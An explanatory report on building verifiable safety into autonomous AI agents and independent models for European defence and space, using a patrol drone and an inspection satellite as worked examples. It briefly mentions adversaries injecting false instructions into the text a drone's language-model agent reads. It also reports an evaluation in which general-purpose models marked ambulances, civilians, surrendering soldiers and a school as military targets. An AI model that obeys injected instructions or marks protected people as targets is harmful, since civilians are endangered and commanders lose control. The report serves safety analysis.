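# Safety by design for autonomous AI agents and independent AI models in defence and space

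## What safety by design means for defence and space AI

Safety by design means building a system so that stated safety properties follow from its structure and other people can check those properties before the system goes into use. The usual alternative is to build first, test afterwards and patch what goes wrong. Railway interlocking is an old example of safety by design. The mechanism physically stops a signaller from setting two conflicting routes, so preventing such conflicts doesn't depend on the signaller's attention. The approach is harder to apply to AI because much of an AI system's behaviour is learned from data rather than written down as rules.

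In October 2025 the European Commission promised safety by design for military and space AI in its *Apply AI Strategy*, a plan for spreading AI through European industry and government. In section 2.4, it undertook to support "sovereign frontier models and agentic AI systems, ensuring safety is embedded by design". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and agentic systems use such models to choose and carry out actions. The promise comes at the end of a paragraph about space, but the list of actions below it also covers defence.

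That list has three entries. The Commission will speed up work on European systems for command and control and for situational awareness (knowing who and what is where), with autonomous features for projects such as the planned "Drone Wall". It will set up highly secured computing capacity for training defence and space models, possibly as an "AI factory" or "gigafactory", the EU's names for its large AI computing centres. It will also support the "AI compliance" of space manufacturing and operations, in orbit and on the ground. None of the entries mentions safety. Secured computing helps make AI "sovereign", since it lets Europeans train a model at home and protect it from theft or tampering, but it doesn't ensure that the model behaves safely.

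### What has followed

Six weeks later the European Commission's *EU Defence Industry Transformation Roadmap* (2025) added detail to part of the computing promise. Young defence companies are to get access to the AI factories and gigafactories, and a European Defence Data Space for sharing military data should exist by 2028. The Commission also said it would propose ways for member states to recognise each other's certification of defence technology. The roadmap emphasises speed throughout and lists risk-taking among the habits that should become normal in European defence development.

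Money for military research comes mainly from the European Defence Fund, a grant programme with nearly €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its 2026 programme offers €1 billion across 31 topics, according to the European Commission's *The European Defence Fund in detail*. No topic title in the European Commission's *2026 call topic descriptions* (2025) refers to a frontier model or an agentic system, but three topics cover related subjects.

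The closest topic is a framework for AI in military decision-making and training. Applicants must work on resistance to attacks, including poisoning of the training data, and on "graceful degradation" when information is poor. The AI must explain its decisions, comply with international law and rules of engagement, and leave final authority with human operators. These requirements cover much of safety by design in some form. However, the European Commission rules out prototyping, testing, qualification and certification under this topic. A consortium can run partial tests during design, but it does not have to use the grant to show that a finished system has the required features.

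A second topic provides €7 million to organise a contest for swarms of small robots and drones that detect threats on the ground. The Commission acknowledges in the call that the field lacks standard benchmarks and objective evaluation, and the contest is meant to supply both. Two people will independently label part of the test data, and the organisers should estimate whether differences in results are statistically significant. These steps should help measure how often a system errs. The systems should recognise classes of threat known beforehand, but recognising unexpected ones is optional.

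The largest of the three, at €90 million, is a semi-autonomous naval vessel. It requires qualification, which the European Commission defines as demonstrating with objective evidence that a design meets its specified requirements. Certification by a national authority is optional. None of these projects has received money yet. The Brussels Times reported that the 2026 calls drew 612 proposals, with results due by March 2027.

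Outside the Fund, the Commission has chosen a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The aim is to give businesses, researchers and public institutions an advanced model in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. This would be a European frontier model, but none of the reported aims are specific to defence.

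On 30 November 2026, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a blueprint that makes defence and space one of six priority sectors. It lists certification of AI models as one of four conditions for success, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026). StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri de valorificare* reported that the blueprint's ten initiatives include "responsible" defence systems at European level, and that the Commission will take stock in March 2027. For now these are an adviser's recommendations, but certification would at least force someone to write down what a model must satisfy.

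No call or funded model so far appears to define safety by design. The nearest phrase is "explainability-by-design", in the decision-making topic, but a system can be explainable without being safe. For example, an operator may understand why a drone attacked the wrong vehicle. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, does not provide a definition for weapons either, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Anyone who wants to hold the Commission to its promise therefore has to work out what the promise requires, starting with the meaning of the words.

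### Independent and autonomous

In the Commission's sentence, "sovereign" refers to who controls the model, and "independent" is a plainer word for this. A model is independent if a state or operator can train or adapt, host, inspect and change it without relying on a foreign supplier.

In mid-June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the block in early July, according to cash.ch's *Nach US-Blockade*. A European air force that planned its missions with either model would have had to stop or find a substitute. According to the International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian think tank, Europe would need to avoid this by having control over, or uninterrupted access to, the data centres and chips, the models, and the applications built on them. Owning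 the application alone is not enough. The Defence Fund requires recipients to have their base and management in the EU, but its decision-making topic also requires them to use "pre-existing foundation models" (large general models that others have already trained), and that requirement sets no condition on where the models come from.

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A language-model agent is an autonomous agent whose plans come from a large language model that can call software tools.

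A system can be independent without being autonomous, or the reverse. If a defence ministry trains its own model to summarise intelligence reports, and an officer reads every summary before anyone acts on it, the model is independent but not autonomous. A drone that picks its own route and targets is autonomous, but it is not independent if a foreign company hosts its model and can withdraw it. Independence alone therefore does not make an agent safe, although it does determine what the owner can check.

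Autonomy also comes in degrees, which official texts do not always distinguish. In the vessel topic, the European Commission uses "autonomy" for operation with a "human-on-the-loop", and includes the self-protection weapons on board. A person on the loop watches and can step in, while a person *in* the loop must approve before the system acts. In the decision-making topic, the Commission accepts either arrangement, provided that the human keeps final authority. But if the human does not respond, a weapon that needs approval will not fire, whereas one that a person can only veto will fire after ten seconds of inattention or if the radio link is jammed.

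A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules, such as a neural network that recognises vehicles in camera images. Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements are right for the real use. For example, a drone that never leaves its mapped patrol zone passes verification, but validation has failed if someone drew that zone over a hospital. Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, backed by evidence that others can examine.

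### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a stronger thing than assurance in general. It is a property shown to hold for a described system, under stated assumptions about its environment, by a named method. Write P for the property, M for the description of the system and A for the set of environments that the assumptions allow. The claim is then:

*for every environment e in A, every possible run of M in e satisfies P.*

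The method is what justifies believing that line. A mathematical proof can cover every run, whereas a test campaign covers only the runs carried out, and behaviour in any other run has to be inferred from them.

"This drone is safe" is worded like a guarantee but lacks the parts a guarantee needs. The table compares it with a claim that has them, using invented figures.

| Part | Left open by "this drone is safe" | Supplied by a usable claim |
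|---|---|---|
| Property | Whether "safe" means no crashes, no straying or no unlawful strikes | The drone never leaves patrol zone Z |
| System description | Which airframe, software version and trained model | Airframe B with flight software 4.2 |
| Assumptions | Weather, jamming, damage, what the crew does | Wind below 15 m/s, position error below 10 m, all control surfaces working |
| Method | Proof, simulation, flight trials or the maker's word | Proof about a model of the flight controller, with flight trials to check that the model matches the aircraft |

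The usable claim is much narrower because it has to be checkable. It does not cover the weapon. If an opponent jams satellite navigation and the position error grows to 200 metres, the proof is still correct but no longer applies. It also does not apply to software version 4.3 until someone redoes the proof or shows that the software change does not affect it.

Checking the Defence Fund's own requirements against the four parts shows that some are promising and others vague. For the naval vessel, the European Commission asks for re-routing that complies with the 1972 international rules on preventing collisions at sea, points to a NATO standard for waves and wind, and requires trials in harbour and at sea, including in congested and shallow water. An applicant could turn that into a guarantee, or at least a serious attempt at one. The corresponding requirement on the use of force, in the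 decision-making topic, is "Compliance with international laws and military engagement rules". This names a property at most, without specifying the conditions under which it should hold or how anyone would show that it does.

For learned components, the claim often has to be a statistical one, that P fails in no more than some small fraction of runs. IO+'s *How Airbus is building Europe’s autonomous defense shield* (2026), based on a talk by Matthieu Gallas, who leads research on autonomous systems at Airbus, calls certification the biggest bottleneck for this reason. Aviation authorities know how to certify systems whose outcomes are all hard-coded and predictable, but AI requires them to use statistics instead. That change is hard but intelligible in civil aviation. War adds a further problem, because a failure rate is meaningful only relative to how often each situation occurs, and the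 enemy partly determines that.

### Why defence and space are hard

A recognition system might fail on 1% of test images, all of them showing vehicles under a certain kind of netting. That may be a fair estimate of the risk when nobody is trying to make the system fail, but if an opponent discovers that the netting works, the failure rate can approach 100%. The original test results would not reveal this risk. The war in Ukraine provides a milder example. The assumption that satellite signals would be available held for decades, but deliberate jamming has become so common there that, as IO+ reported, aircraft and drones now need to navigate without them.

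Updates then come fast, since each side has to respond to the other. The European Commission reports that young defence companies in Ukraine deliver drones and software within weeks, and it wants Europe to learn from this. Each update changes the system description, so the old guarantee may no longer hold. In the same document, the Commission rightly complains that evaluation is already slow and that certification rules differ between member states. Mutual recognition of certificates saves repeating the work in another country, but it does not make the first certificate quicker to earn or keep it valid after the next update.

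Secrecy reduces the available evidence and makes it harder to check. The European Commission identifies limited access to shared data as an obstacle to military AI. Designers may have few examples of the conditions that matter most, and outside reviewers may lack the clearance to see those that exist. Methods for training a shared model without pooling the raw data help with the shortage of examples but do little for reviewers who lack clearance.

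Finally, the use of weapons must comply with the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, to refrain when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions. Applying these rules requires judgement about particular circumstances, and "excessive" has no agreed numerical threshold that an engineer could put into P. Better performance does not ensure compliance. The European Commission cites a report by the Center for Strategic & International Studies, an American think tank, which found that AI navigation raised Ukrainian drones' chance of hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. That improvement explains why armies want the technology, but the figures don't measure whether the targets were lawful.

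Space systems face different problems. Operators can rarely repair a satellite's hardware after launch, so a fault usually lasts for the rest of the mission. Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, too long for someone on Earth to steer a vehicle around an obstacle there. A satellite in low Earth orbit is within sight of a given ground station for only about ten minutes at a time, and may have to handle an emergency alone between passes. Charged particles can flip a bit in its memory, causing correct software to compute a wrong answer. Developers also have few flights to learn from. A car maker can collect data from millions of kilometres of driving, but the team behind a new kind of spacecraft may have no earlier flight and must rely on simulation.

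Safety guarantees therefore tend to have different weak points in space and defence. In space, the assumptions behind a guarantee are fairly stable because orbital mechanics and radiation do not adapt to defeat a spacecraft, but there is little flight evidence to confirm that those assumptions are right. A drone force at war gathers evidence every day, but it goes out of date as the enemy adapts. Military satellites can have both problems.

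### Two running examples

This report applies the methods to two hypothetical systems. One is an inspection satellite, a small spacecraft that approaches another satellite, flies around it and photographs it to check for damage. A neural network estimates the other satellite's distance and orientation from camera images, and a controller uses those estimates to fire the thrusters. The inspector must never come closer than a set distance, because a collision could destroy both craft and scatter debris across the orbit. Sun glare may make the network's estimates wrong. The other satellite may be tumbling, or, if it belongs to an unfriendly state, that state may move it deliberately. The inspector's operators cannot intervene for most of each orbit.

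The other is an armed patrol drone that watches a stretch of territory. It may release its weapon only with valid authorisation, meaning an order for this target and this area, from a person entitled to give it, that has not expired or been withdrawn. A learned component picks out vehicles and people in the camera images. A language-model agent, running on an independent model, plans the route, reads incoming reports and can call a software tool that requests authorisation. Opponents will jam the drone's radio, put out decoys, and try to insert false instructions into the text the agent reads.

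Part of the authorisation rule is quite tractable, although the rule looks like the hardest requirement of all. A small piece of ordinary software and the wiring around it determine whether the weapon can release without a valid order, and engineers can inspect both and perhaps prove them correct. Such a proof would not show that the vehicle in the picture is the one the officer believed she was authorising a strike on, because that depends on the neural network, the camera and the enemy's decoys.

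## Stating what the system must never do

A system can meet every one of its requirements and still kill the wrong people if one of those requirements is bad. Something close to this happened in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.

### The Patriot shootings

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. Its computer recognised these by features such as their flight profile and the lack of a reply from IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio system that answers an automatic challenge. The Tornado was descending to land, its path fitted the profile, and its IFF did not answer. The Patriot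 crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, but the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry named those rules among eight contributory factors. Another was the programmed criteria, which were "very broad" because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Other factors included the battery's communications equipment, which was still in transit from the US, and a fault in the Tornado's IFF, of which the aircrew had no warning. A minister repeated the criticism of the criteria and the rules to Parliament (Hansard, 2004).

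US Central Command instead attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. Both accounts can be true, but only the British one explains why an aircraft without a working transponder would look like a missile.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, over central Iraq. Two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken his F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, and each one's report made the others more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The investigation's published summary did not explain the original mistake, so the evidence against the criteria is much weaker here. The case does show that agreement between observers proves little if they may all be wrong for the same reason.

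The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the criteria misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as hostile, about four friendly aircraft would be flagged for every nine real missiles.

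A functional insufficiency occurs when a system causes harm even though it does what its designers specified and no part of it breaks. The Tornado case only partly fits, because the aircraft's IFF had failed, although Patriot itself had not. A clearer example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, which *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) cites as a requirements error. Investigators concluded that the software had probably mistaken the jolt of the landing legs unfolding for touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The jolt was normal, but nobody had written into the software requirements that the program must ignore it.

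### From a loss to an unsafe action

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, is a way of looking for such gaps before an accident. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, then the hazards, meaning system states that can lead to a loss. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. For every command in the diagram, the analyst asks how giving it, withholding it or mistiming it could create a hazard, and writes a constraint to prevent that.

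In a thesis that Leveson supervised, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) applied the same theory retrospectively to the Tornado incident. He identified three hazards: a friendly aircraft was within range, the battery did not identify it as friendly, and the battery engaged it. The first is unavoidable while aircraft and batteries have to share the same sky, so the constraints apply to the other two. McCarthy called for a backup means of identification and a way to stop an engagement after launch. A search for broken parts would have found the fault in the Tornado's power supply, but could easily have missed the need for both of these safeguards.

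The table applies the questions to the patrol drone and the inspection satellite.

| How a command becomes unsafe | Patrol drone | Inspection satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The weapon releases on an order for a different vehicle | The thrusters push towards the target because the distance estimate is wrong |
| Not given | Nothing cancels the release when the officer withdraws the order | No retreat burn follows when the target starts to tumble |
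| Given too early or too late | The weapon releases after the order has expired | The retreat burn starts when it is too late to stop |
| Stopped too soon | The drone stops checking the order once the weapon is armed | The braking burn ends while the craft are still closing |

The analyst then asks why each of these might happen. In Leveson's theory, the usual reason is that a controller's model of the process no longer matches its actual state. Suppose an officer withdraws an order at 12:04 and jamming blocks the message. The drone's record still shows a valid order, though every component is working. One remedy is to make orders expire after 60 seconds unless the officer renews them. A jammed drone then soon can't fire at all, which a commander may or may not accept.

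### Setting the operational domain

The operational domain is the set of conditions under which the requirement must hold. Designers define it by listing the factors that affect each hazard, setting a range for each, and specifying how the system will detect that it has left a range and what it will do then. For the satellite, they might limit the domain to cases where the Sun is at least 30 degrees from the camera's line of sight and the target rotates more slowly than 2 degrees per second.

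The other satellite's behaviour is harder to specify. The convenient assumption that the target does not manoeuvre fails if its owner decides to manoeuvre it. The designers could instead assume a maximum acceleration for the target, which makes the domain wider and the safe distance longer.

A domain should also cover who else is around and how often. Patriot's protocol suited a battery that faced many missiles and was in contact with its headquarters. The battery that shot down the Tornado instead operated where friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles, and its only link to headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

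### Writing the requirement in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about a run, treated as a sequence of moments. These symbols are enough for both examples:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p holds now and at every later moment |
| F p | p holds now or at some later moment |
| H p | p has held at every moment up to and including now |
| O p | p has held at least once, now or earlier |
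| p S q | q held at some moment up to now, and p has held at every moment since |
| p → q | if p holds, q holds |
| ¬p | p does not hold |

If *d* is the distance to the target in metres and the limit is 30, the satellite's requirement is:

*G (d > 30)*

Writing the rule down means deciding what *d* measures. It has to be the distance between the nearest points of the two craft. If *d* runs from centre to centre, and solar panels reach 12 metres from the centre of one craft and 3 metres from the centre of the other, a permitted distance of just over 30 metres can leave a gap of only about 15 metres.

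The software never sees *d*. It sees the neural network's estimate, *e*. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than 5 metres. Then keeping *e* above 35 keeps *d* above 30, and the requirement splits in two:

*G (|e − d| ≤ 5)* and *G (e > 35)*

The first is a requirement on the network and the second on the controller, and together they imply the original. The split puts the difficulty in the right place, since the controller is ordinary software and the network isn't. (A separate monitor can enforce the second limit in flight.)

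The formula must also include the domain. Let A mean "conditions are inside the domain". Then *G ((H A) → (d > 30))* requires the distance to stay above the limit for as long as conditions have stayed inside the domain. The more obvious formula, *(G A) → (G (d > 30))*, is too weak, because if conditions leave the domain in the last minute of a mission, a collision in the first minute would still satisfy it.

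A satellite that never approaches anything satisfies all of this, so the mission also needs a requirement that something eventually happens, such as *F photographed*. Mavridou and colleagues give an example from an experimental NASA rover, which must eventually reach a traffic cone once it is on its path. A log can prove that a craft came too close, but if it stops before the rover reaches the cone, it can't prove that the rover failed, because the rover might have got there later. They therefore use a version of the logic for finite runs, which treats the end of the log as the end of the run.

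For the patrol drone, let *release* mean that it releases its weapon at a particular target, and *issued* that an entitled person issues an order for that target and area. A first attempt at the rule is:

*G (release → O issued)*

Now take a run in which the officer issues the order at 12:00 and withdraws it at 12:04, and the drone releases its weapon at 12:05. The formula is true of this run, because an order did once exist. With *cancelled* covering both withdrawal and expiry, the corrected formula is:

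*G (release → (¬cancelled S issued))*

This one is false for the same run, as it should be. It still needs a condition that the target is inside the authorised area at release, since a vehicle can drive out of that area. It also allows two releases on a single order, and someone has to decide whether that is right.

Few officers or engineers read such formulas comfortably. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write requirements in restricted English, called FRETISH, and translates these into logic. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which applies the tool to a robot that helps people dress, lists the fields of a FRETISH sentence: scope, condition, component, "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. The drone's rule might be written "In patrol mode, the weapon controller shall always satisfy (release => authorised)".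 The scope, "in patrol mode", is a mistake because the rule would not apply while the drone flies home. The probability field suits learned components, for which "always" is rarely achievable.

FRET can also check whether a set of requirements is realisable, meaning that some system could meet them whatever its environment does. For example, a requirement that an inspector spacecraft always stay at least 30 metres from its target is unrealisable if the target has stronger thrusters and is free to chase the inspector.

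### Letting language models translate

Translating hundreds of requirements by hand is slow and needs scarce specialists. Mavridou and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center propose a tool called REACT that uses a large language model for part of the work. The model turns a plain English requirement into several candidate sentences in restricted English, one for each way of reading it. Software then identifies where the candidates differ and shows the engineer example runs. The engineer accepts or rejects each run until one candidate is left, which a tool such as FRET translates into logic. Other modules check for conflicts between requirements and generate test cases.

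This would work well on the drone's rule. An engineer who has never seen the symbol S can look at the 12:05 release and say that it must not happen. However, the check only covers differences between candidates, so if the language model omits withdrawal from all of them, the check will miss the omission. Someone who knows the mission, and preferably did not write the original text, still needs to compare the final requirement with the list of hazards.

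REACT's translation error rate is unknown, because *Fighting AI with AI* is a research idea paper and reports no error rates. Some evidence supports the intermediate step. In one project described in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), going through FRETISH was significantly more accurate than having a model write temporal logic directly. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) presents Req2LTL, a translator for aerospace requirements. Its developers can't release the full code and the industrial data for confidentiality reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the test that would matter most to a defence buyer.

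The companion tool, SemaLens, connects formulas to camera images. For the rover, a vision-language model called CLIP compares each image with captions for "on path" and "cone encounter", and the tool counts a statement as true if the similarity score exceeds 0.4. The temporal logic is exact, but a neural network and a threshold that somebody picked determine which basic statements count as true. Mavridou and colleagues acknowledge that vision-language models still handle complex spatial relationships poorly. They also plan to use these models to measure which conditions a test set covers, and to generate new test images with diffusion models, which produce pictures from a written description.

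### Requirements that resist

"Do not attack civilians" is easy to write as *G (release → ¬civilian)*, but no sensor measures whether someone is a civilian. In the law of war, that depends on whether the person belongs to an armed force, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. A man with a rifle beside a road may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons can't understand the subtle clues that reveal people's intentions. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, and soldiers watching a screen misread people too. But its point about the clues matters to anyone writing requirements, because a designer can't specify a detector for something the image may not contain.

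Current general-purpose models do badly even when the clues are plain. The evaluation firm Vals AI asked several to mark military targets in computer-generated drone footage. Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and 14 civilians in one scene, and several models marked surrendering soldiers, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. In real satellite photographs, Opus 5.5 marked a school beside a military compound in 69% of responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. These models were not designed for targeting, so a specialised system might do much better.

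Proportionality is even harder to specify. One could write *G (release → h ≤ k × a)*, where *h* is the expected civilian harm, *a* the expected military advantage and *k* the exchange rate between them. Even after answering the difficult factual question of how large *h* is, someone would still have to choose *k*, which is a value judgement.

Engineers can replace such requirements with proxies, which are conditions that a machine can check and that usually hold when the original requirement is met.

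| Proxy | Example of a checkable rule | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Area | No release within 500 metres of a listed hospital or school | Buildings missing from the list, and people who have moved since someone drew the map |
| Time | An order lapses after 60 seconds | A child who walks into view after 20 |
| Target class | Release only at objects classified as tanks | Decoys, and a crew trying to surrender |
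| Authorisation | A named officer has approved this target | The officer's own error, especially if she sees only the drone's picture |

The Australian targeting aid Athena AI uses proxies more cautiously, to identify people and objects that an operator may *not* attack (*A method for ethical AI in Defence*, 2022). Missing a hospital would still be a disaster, but the tool doesn't have to establish that anything is a lawful target.

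### Measuring ethics: the ASIMOV programme

ASIMOV, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. It does not build weapons. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, and the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The programme has two phases over 24 months, and one contractor, CoVar, received $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). CoVar represents scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts. Its technology chief called this "a new mathematics of ethics" in comments to Military Embedded Systems.

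Another contractor, Kitware, has published a scoring method with several partners. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) starts from five principles for military AI, such as reliability and governability, and breaks them down into 135 things that a simulator can measure. The team demonstrated the method on a simulated quadrotor that searches an area and reports what it finds, such as a mobile radar. Each measurement has a difficulty from 0 to 100. For spotting vehicles, the difficulty is the lowest of four ratings, for time of day, rain, fog and altitude. A drone that spots a vehicle through the thickest fog (rated 100) but from the lowest altitude (rated 10) therefore scores only 10.

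That is a sensible caution against inflated scores, but these are factors of the operational domain under another name. They show whether the drone can see the vehicle, not whether anyone should attack it. The scoring is also odd, because failing a test can raise the score. In the first run of the worked example, the drone passes tests of difficulty 30, 50 and 80, and scores the minimum, 30. In the second, it fails the easiest test, which drops out, and its score rises to 50. Its average over both runs is 40, whereas passing everything twice would have given it 30. A separate confidence figure falls from 100% to 83%, so a buyer would have to read both numbers.

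In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) examine how to weigh several ethical measures against each other when a simulation runs too many scenarios for a person to judge each one. They work at the University of New South Wales, which holds an ASIMOV contract. They assume that someone has already found acceptable measures, and they leave anything that can't be measured to the commander. They give each measure a weight based on how much it varies, so if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties count for less because they don't help to choose between the options. This is a logical way to rank options, but it would also play down the best reason for rejecting all of them.

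The formulas also need checking. Akay and colleagues say a measure should weigh less if its variance is similar across all courses of action, but their first formula weights each measure by its entropy, which is highest when the variances are equal. With two courses of action, a measure whose variance is split 50–50 has an entropy of 1, and one whose variance is split 90–10 has an entropy of 0.47. The 50–50 measure, which is less informative, therefore gets about 68% of the combined weight.

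### Should rules of engagement go into code?

Many rules of engagement already specify precisely who may authorise a strike, in which area and against which listed targets. Software applies these rules in the same way at any hour. Lawyers can review the encoded rules before a mission, and investigators can replay the log afterwards. In the Tornado inquiry, the Board could examine the classification criteria because they were in the computer, and it concluded that they were too broad.

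The same case is also the main argument against such rules. A bad rule in software applies at every battery that runs it, and a crew trained to trust the system is unlikely to overrule it with only a minute to decide. Opponents can also learn the rules and exploit them, for instance by parking a radar beside a school. And a commander may come to treat a passed check as proof that a strike is lawful. According to DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), software being tested at West Point addresses that last risk by scoring the commander instead of the weapon. Cadets decide how to use autonomous weapons in set scenarios and get an ethical score and coaching.

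The formula *release → authorised* makes authorisation a necessary condition for release, so if the check wrongly refuses, the drone misses a shot. Patriot's criteria were instead sufficient conditions. Any track that matched them counted as a hostile missile, and the rules then allowed the crew to fire. An error in that kind of rule can kill people directly. The case for encoding prohibitions is therefore much stronger than for encoding permissions, as long as nobody reads the absence of a prohibition as an order to fire.

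Missile defence is the difficult exception, because a battery that wrongly holds its fire may get its own crew killed. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control for Patriot, but accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design.

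## What control over an independent model lets its owner check

An engineer can read the software that checks the patrol drone's orders line by line, but nobody can read the drone's neural network or language model that way. The source of their weights (the parameters set in training) largely determines what the owner can find out about them.

### Three routes to a model

A state can train a model from scratch, adapt an open-weight model (one whose weights are public), or run a foreign supplier's model on national computers.

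Training a model from scratch gives its owner the most control. The owner chooses the data, writes the code and keeps every version of the weights, so it can at least look for the source of a bad behaviour and retrain the model without that source. But there is too much training data for people to read. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per weight. At that rate, a model with 400 billion weights, roughly the size planned for EUROPA, would need 8 trillion tokens. One person reading without sleep would take about 46,000 years to read them, so the owner has to rely on samples and automatic filters.

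Adapting an open-weight model costs far less than training one from scratch. The owner can inspect, freeze and change the weights, but many publishers withhold the original data and training code. A few publish nearly everything. Pythia, a family of research models, comes with its code and copies saved at many points during training, which lets outsiders repeat the process. A ministry choosing between two open models of similar ability should prefer one published this fully.

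Running a supplier's model on national computers mainly gives the owner control over the computers. The owner can keep its prompts secret and log every answer. But the supplier decides what goes into the next version and often seals the weights, so the model is only partly independent. If the supplier's government ordered a cut-off like the American one of June 2026, the installed copy might keep working, but it would stop receiving fixes.

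| What the owner can examine | Trained from the start | Adapted open-weight model | Supplier's model on national computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | All of it, mostly by sampling | Its own additions, and the original data if published | What the supplier discloses |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Training code | Yes | Its own, and the original code if published | Usually not |
| Later changes | The owner makes them | The owner makes them | The supplier makes them, and the owner can test each version |
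| Strongest claim it can support | What went in, how training went and how the model performed | What the owner added and how the model performed | How this version performed in the owner's tests |

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, makes a similar distinction in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. An applicant that uses a ready-made model can rely on the supplier's documents to meet the objectives for much of the training process. If the documents are inadequate, the applicant must meet those objectives itself, which may be impossible without the original data. An applicant that retrains the model must also meet the data and training objectives for the retraining.

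EASA also expects the applicant to deactivate any function of a bought-in model that the system doesn't use. That makes sense for a vision network with an unused output for detecting boats, but it is hard to see how to do it with a large language model. The drone's planner has to read reports and propose routes, but the same weights can also produce poems and malicious code, and these functions can't be switched off separately.

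### Learning assurance, step by step

Learning assurance is EASA's term for the process of showing that a trained model meets its requirements. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. Machine learning adds a second V, which makes a W. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* explains that the first V takes place on the computers used for training and the second on the hardware that will fly. Thales sells defence and space systems, so its claim that this process ensures AI performs only its intended functions deserves some caution, though its description of the steps agrees with EASA's.

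**Data requirements.** The developer first turns the operational domain into requirements on the data. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart at Airbus, also a supplier, works through this step for two hypothetical systems. One locates fighter aircraft in camera images during in-flight refuelling. It has to work under clear and cloudy skies, so the paper specifies four lighting conditions (sunny and cloudy, morning and afternoon), each covering 25% of the images. It also requires developers to sort the images into these four conditions by average brightness. That can't work as written, because a sunny morning and a sunny afternoon can be equally bright. The mistake is harmless in an illustration, but in a real project it could leave one condition almost absent from the data without anyone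 noticing.

The other system recognises targets from a drone. Decoys must appear in 10% of the training images and 40% of the images in one robustness test, but an opponent won't keep to those proportions or to the kinds of decoy shown. More worryingly, the Airbus team gives the system the lowest of five assurance levels, meant for functions with no effect on safety, because a human operator makes the decision. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also made the final decision. The team still recommends full learning assurance for the sake of the mission.

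Secrecy can undermine this step because, as de Cacqueray and colleagues point out, a military customer may not be able to tell the developer how it will use the system. The developer then defines the wrong operational domain, collects the wrong data and tests against the wrong requirements, so the model may pass tests that don't reflect its actual use. The paper suggests involving the customer in training. This is an argument for independence, since a ministry that trains or adapts its own model can use its secret data without showing it to a foreign company.

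**Data checks.** EASA suggests checking that the data cover the domain by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. For the inspection satellite, 15 ranges of Sun angle, 4 of rotation speed and 10 of distance make 600 boxes. With 60,000 images, the average box holds 100, and the developer can see which boxes are empty. But the other satellite's orientation matters too. Describing it with three angles, each divided into 12 ranges, raises the number of boxes to more than a million, so 60,000 images must leave most of them empty. EASA accepts that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

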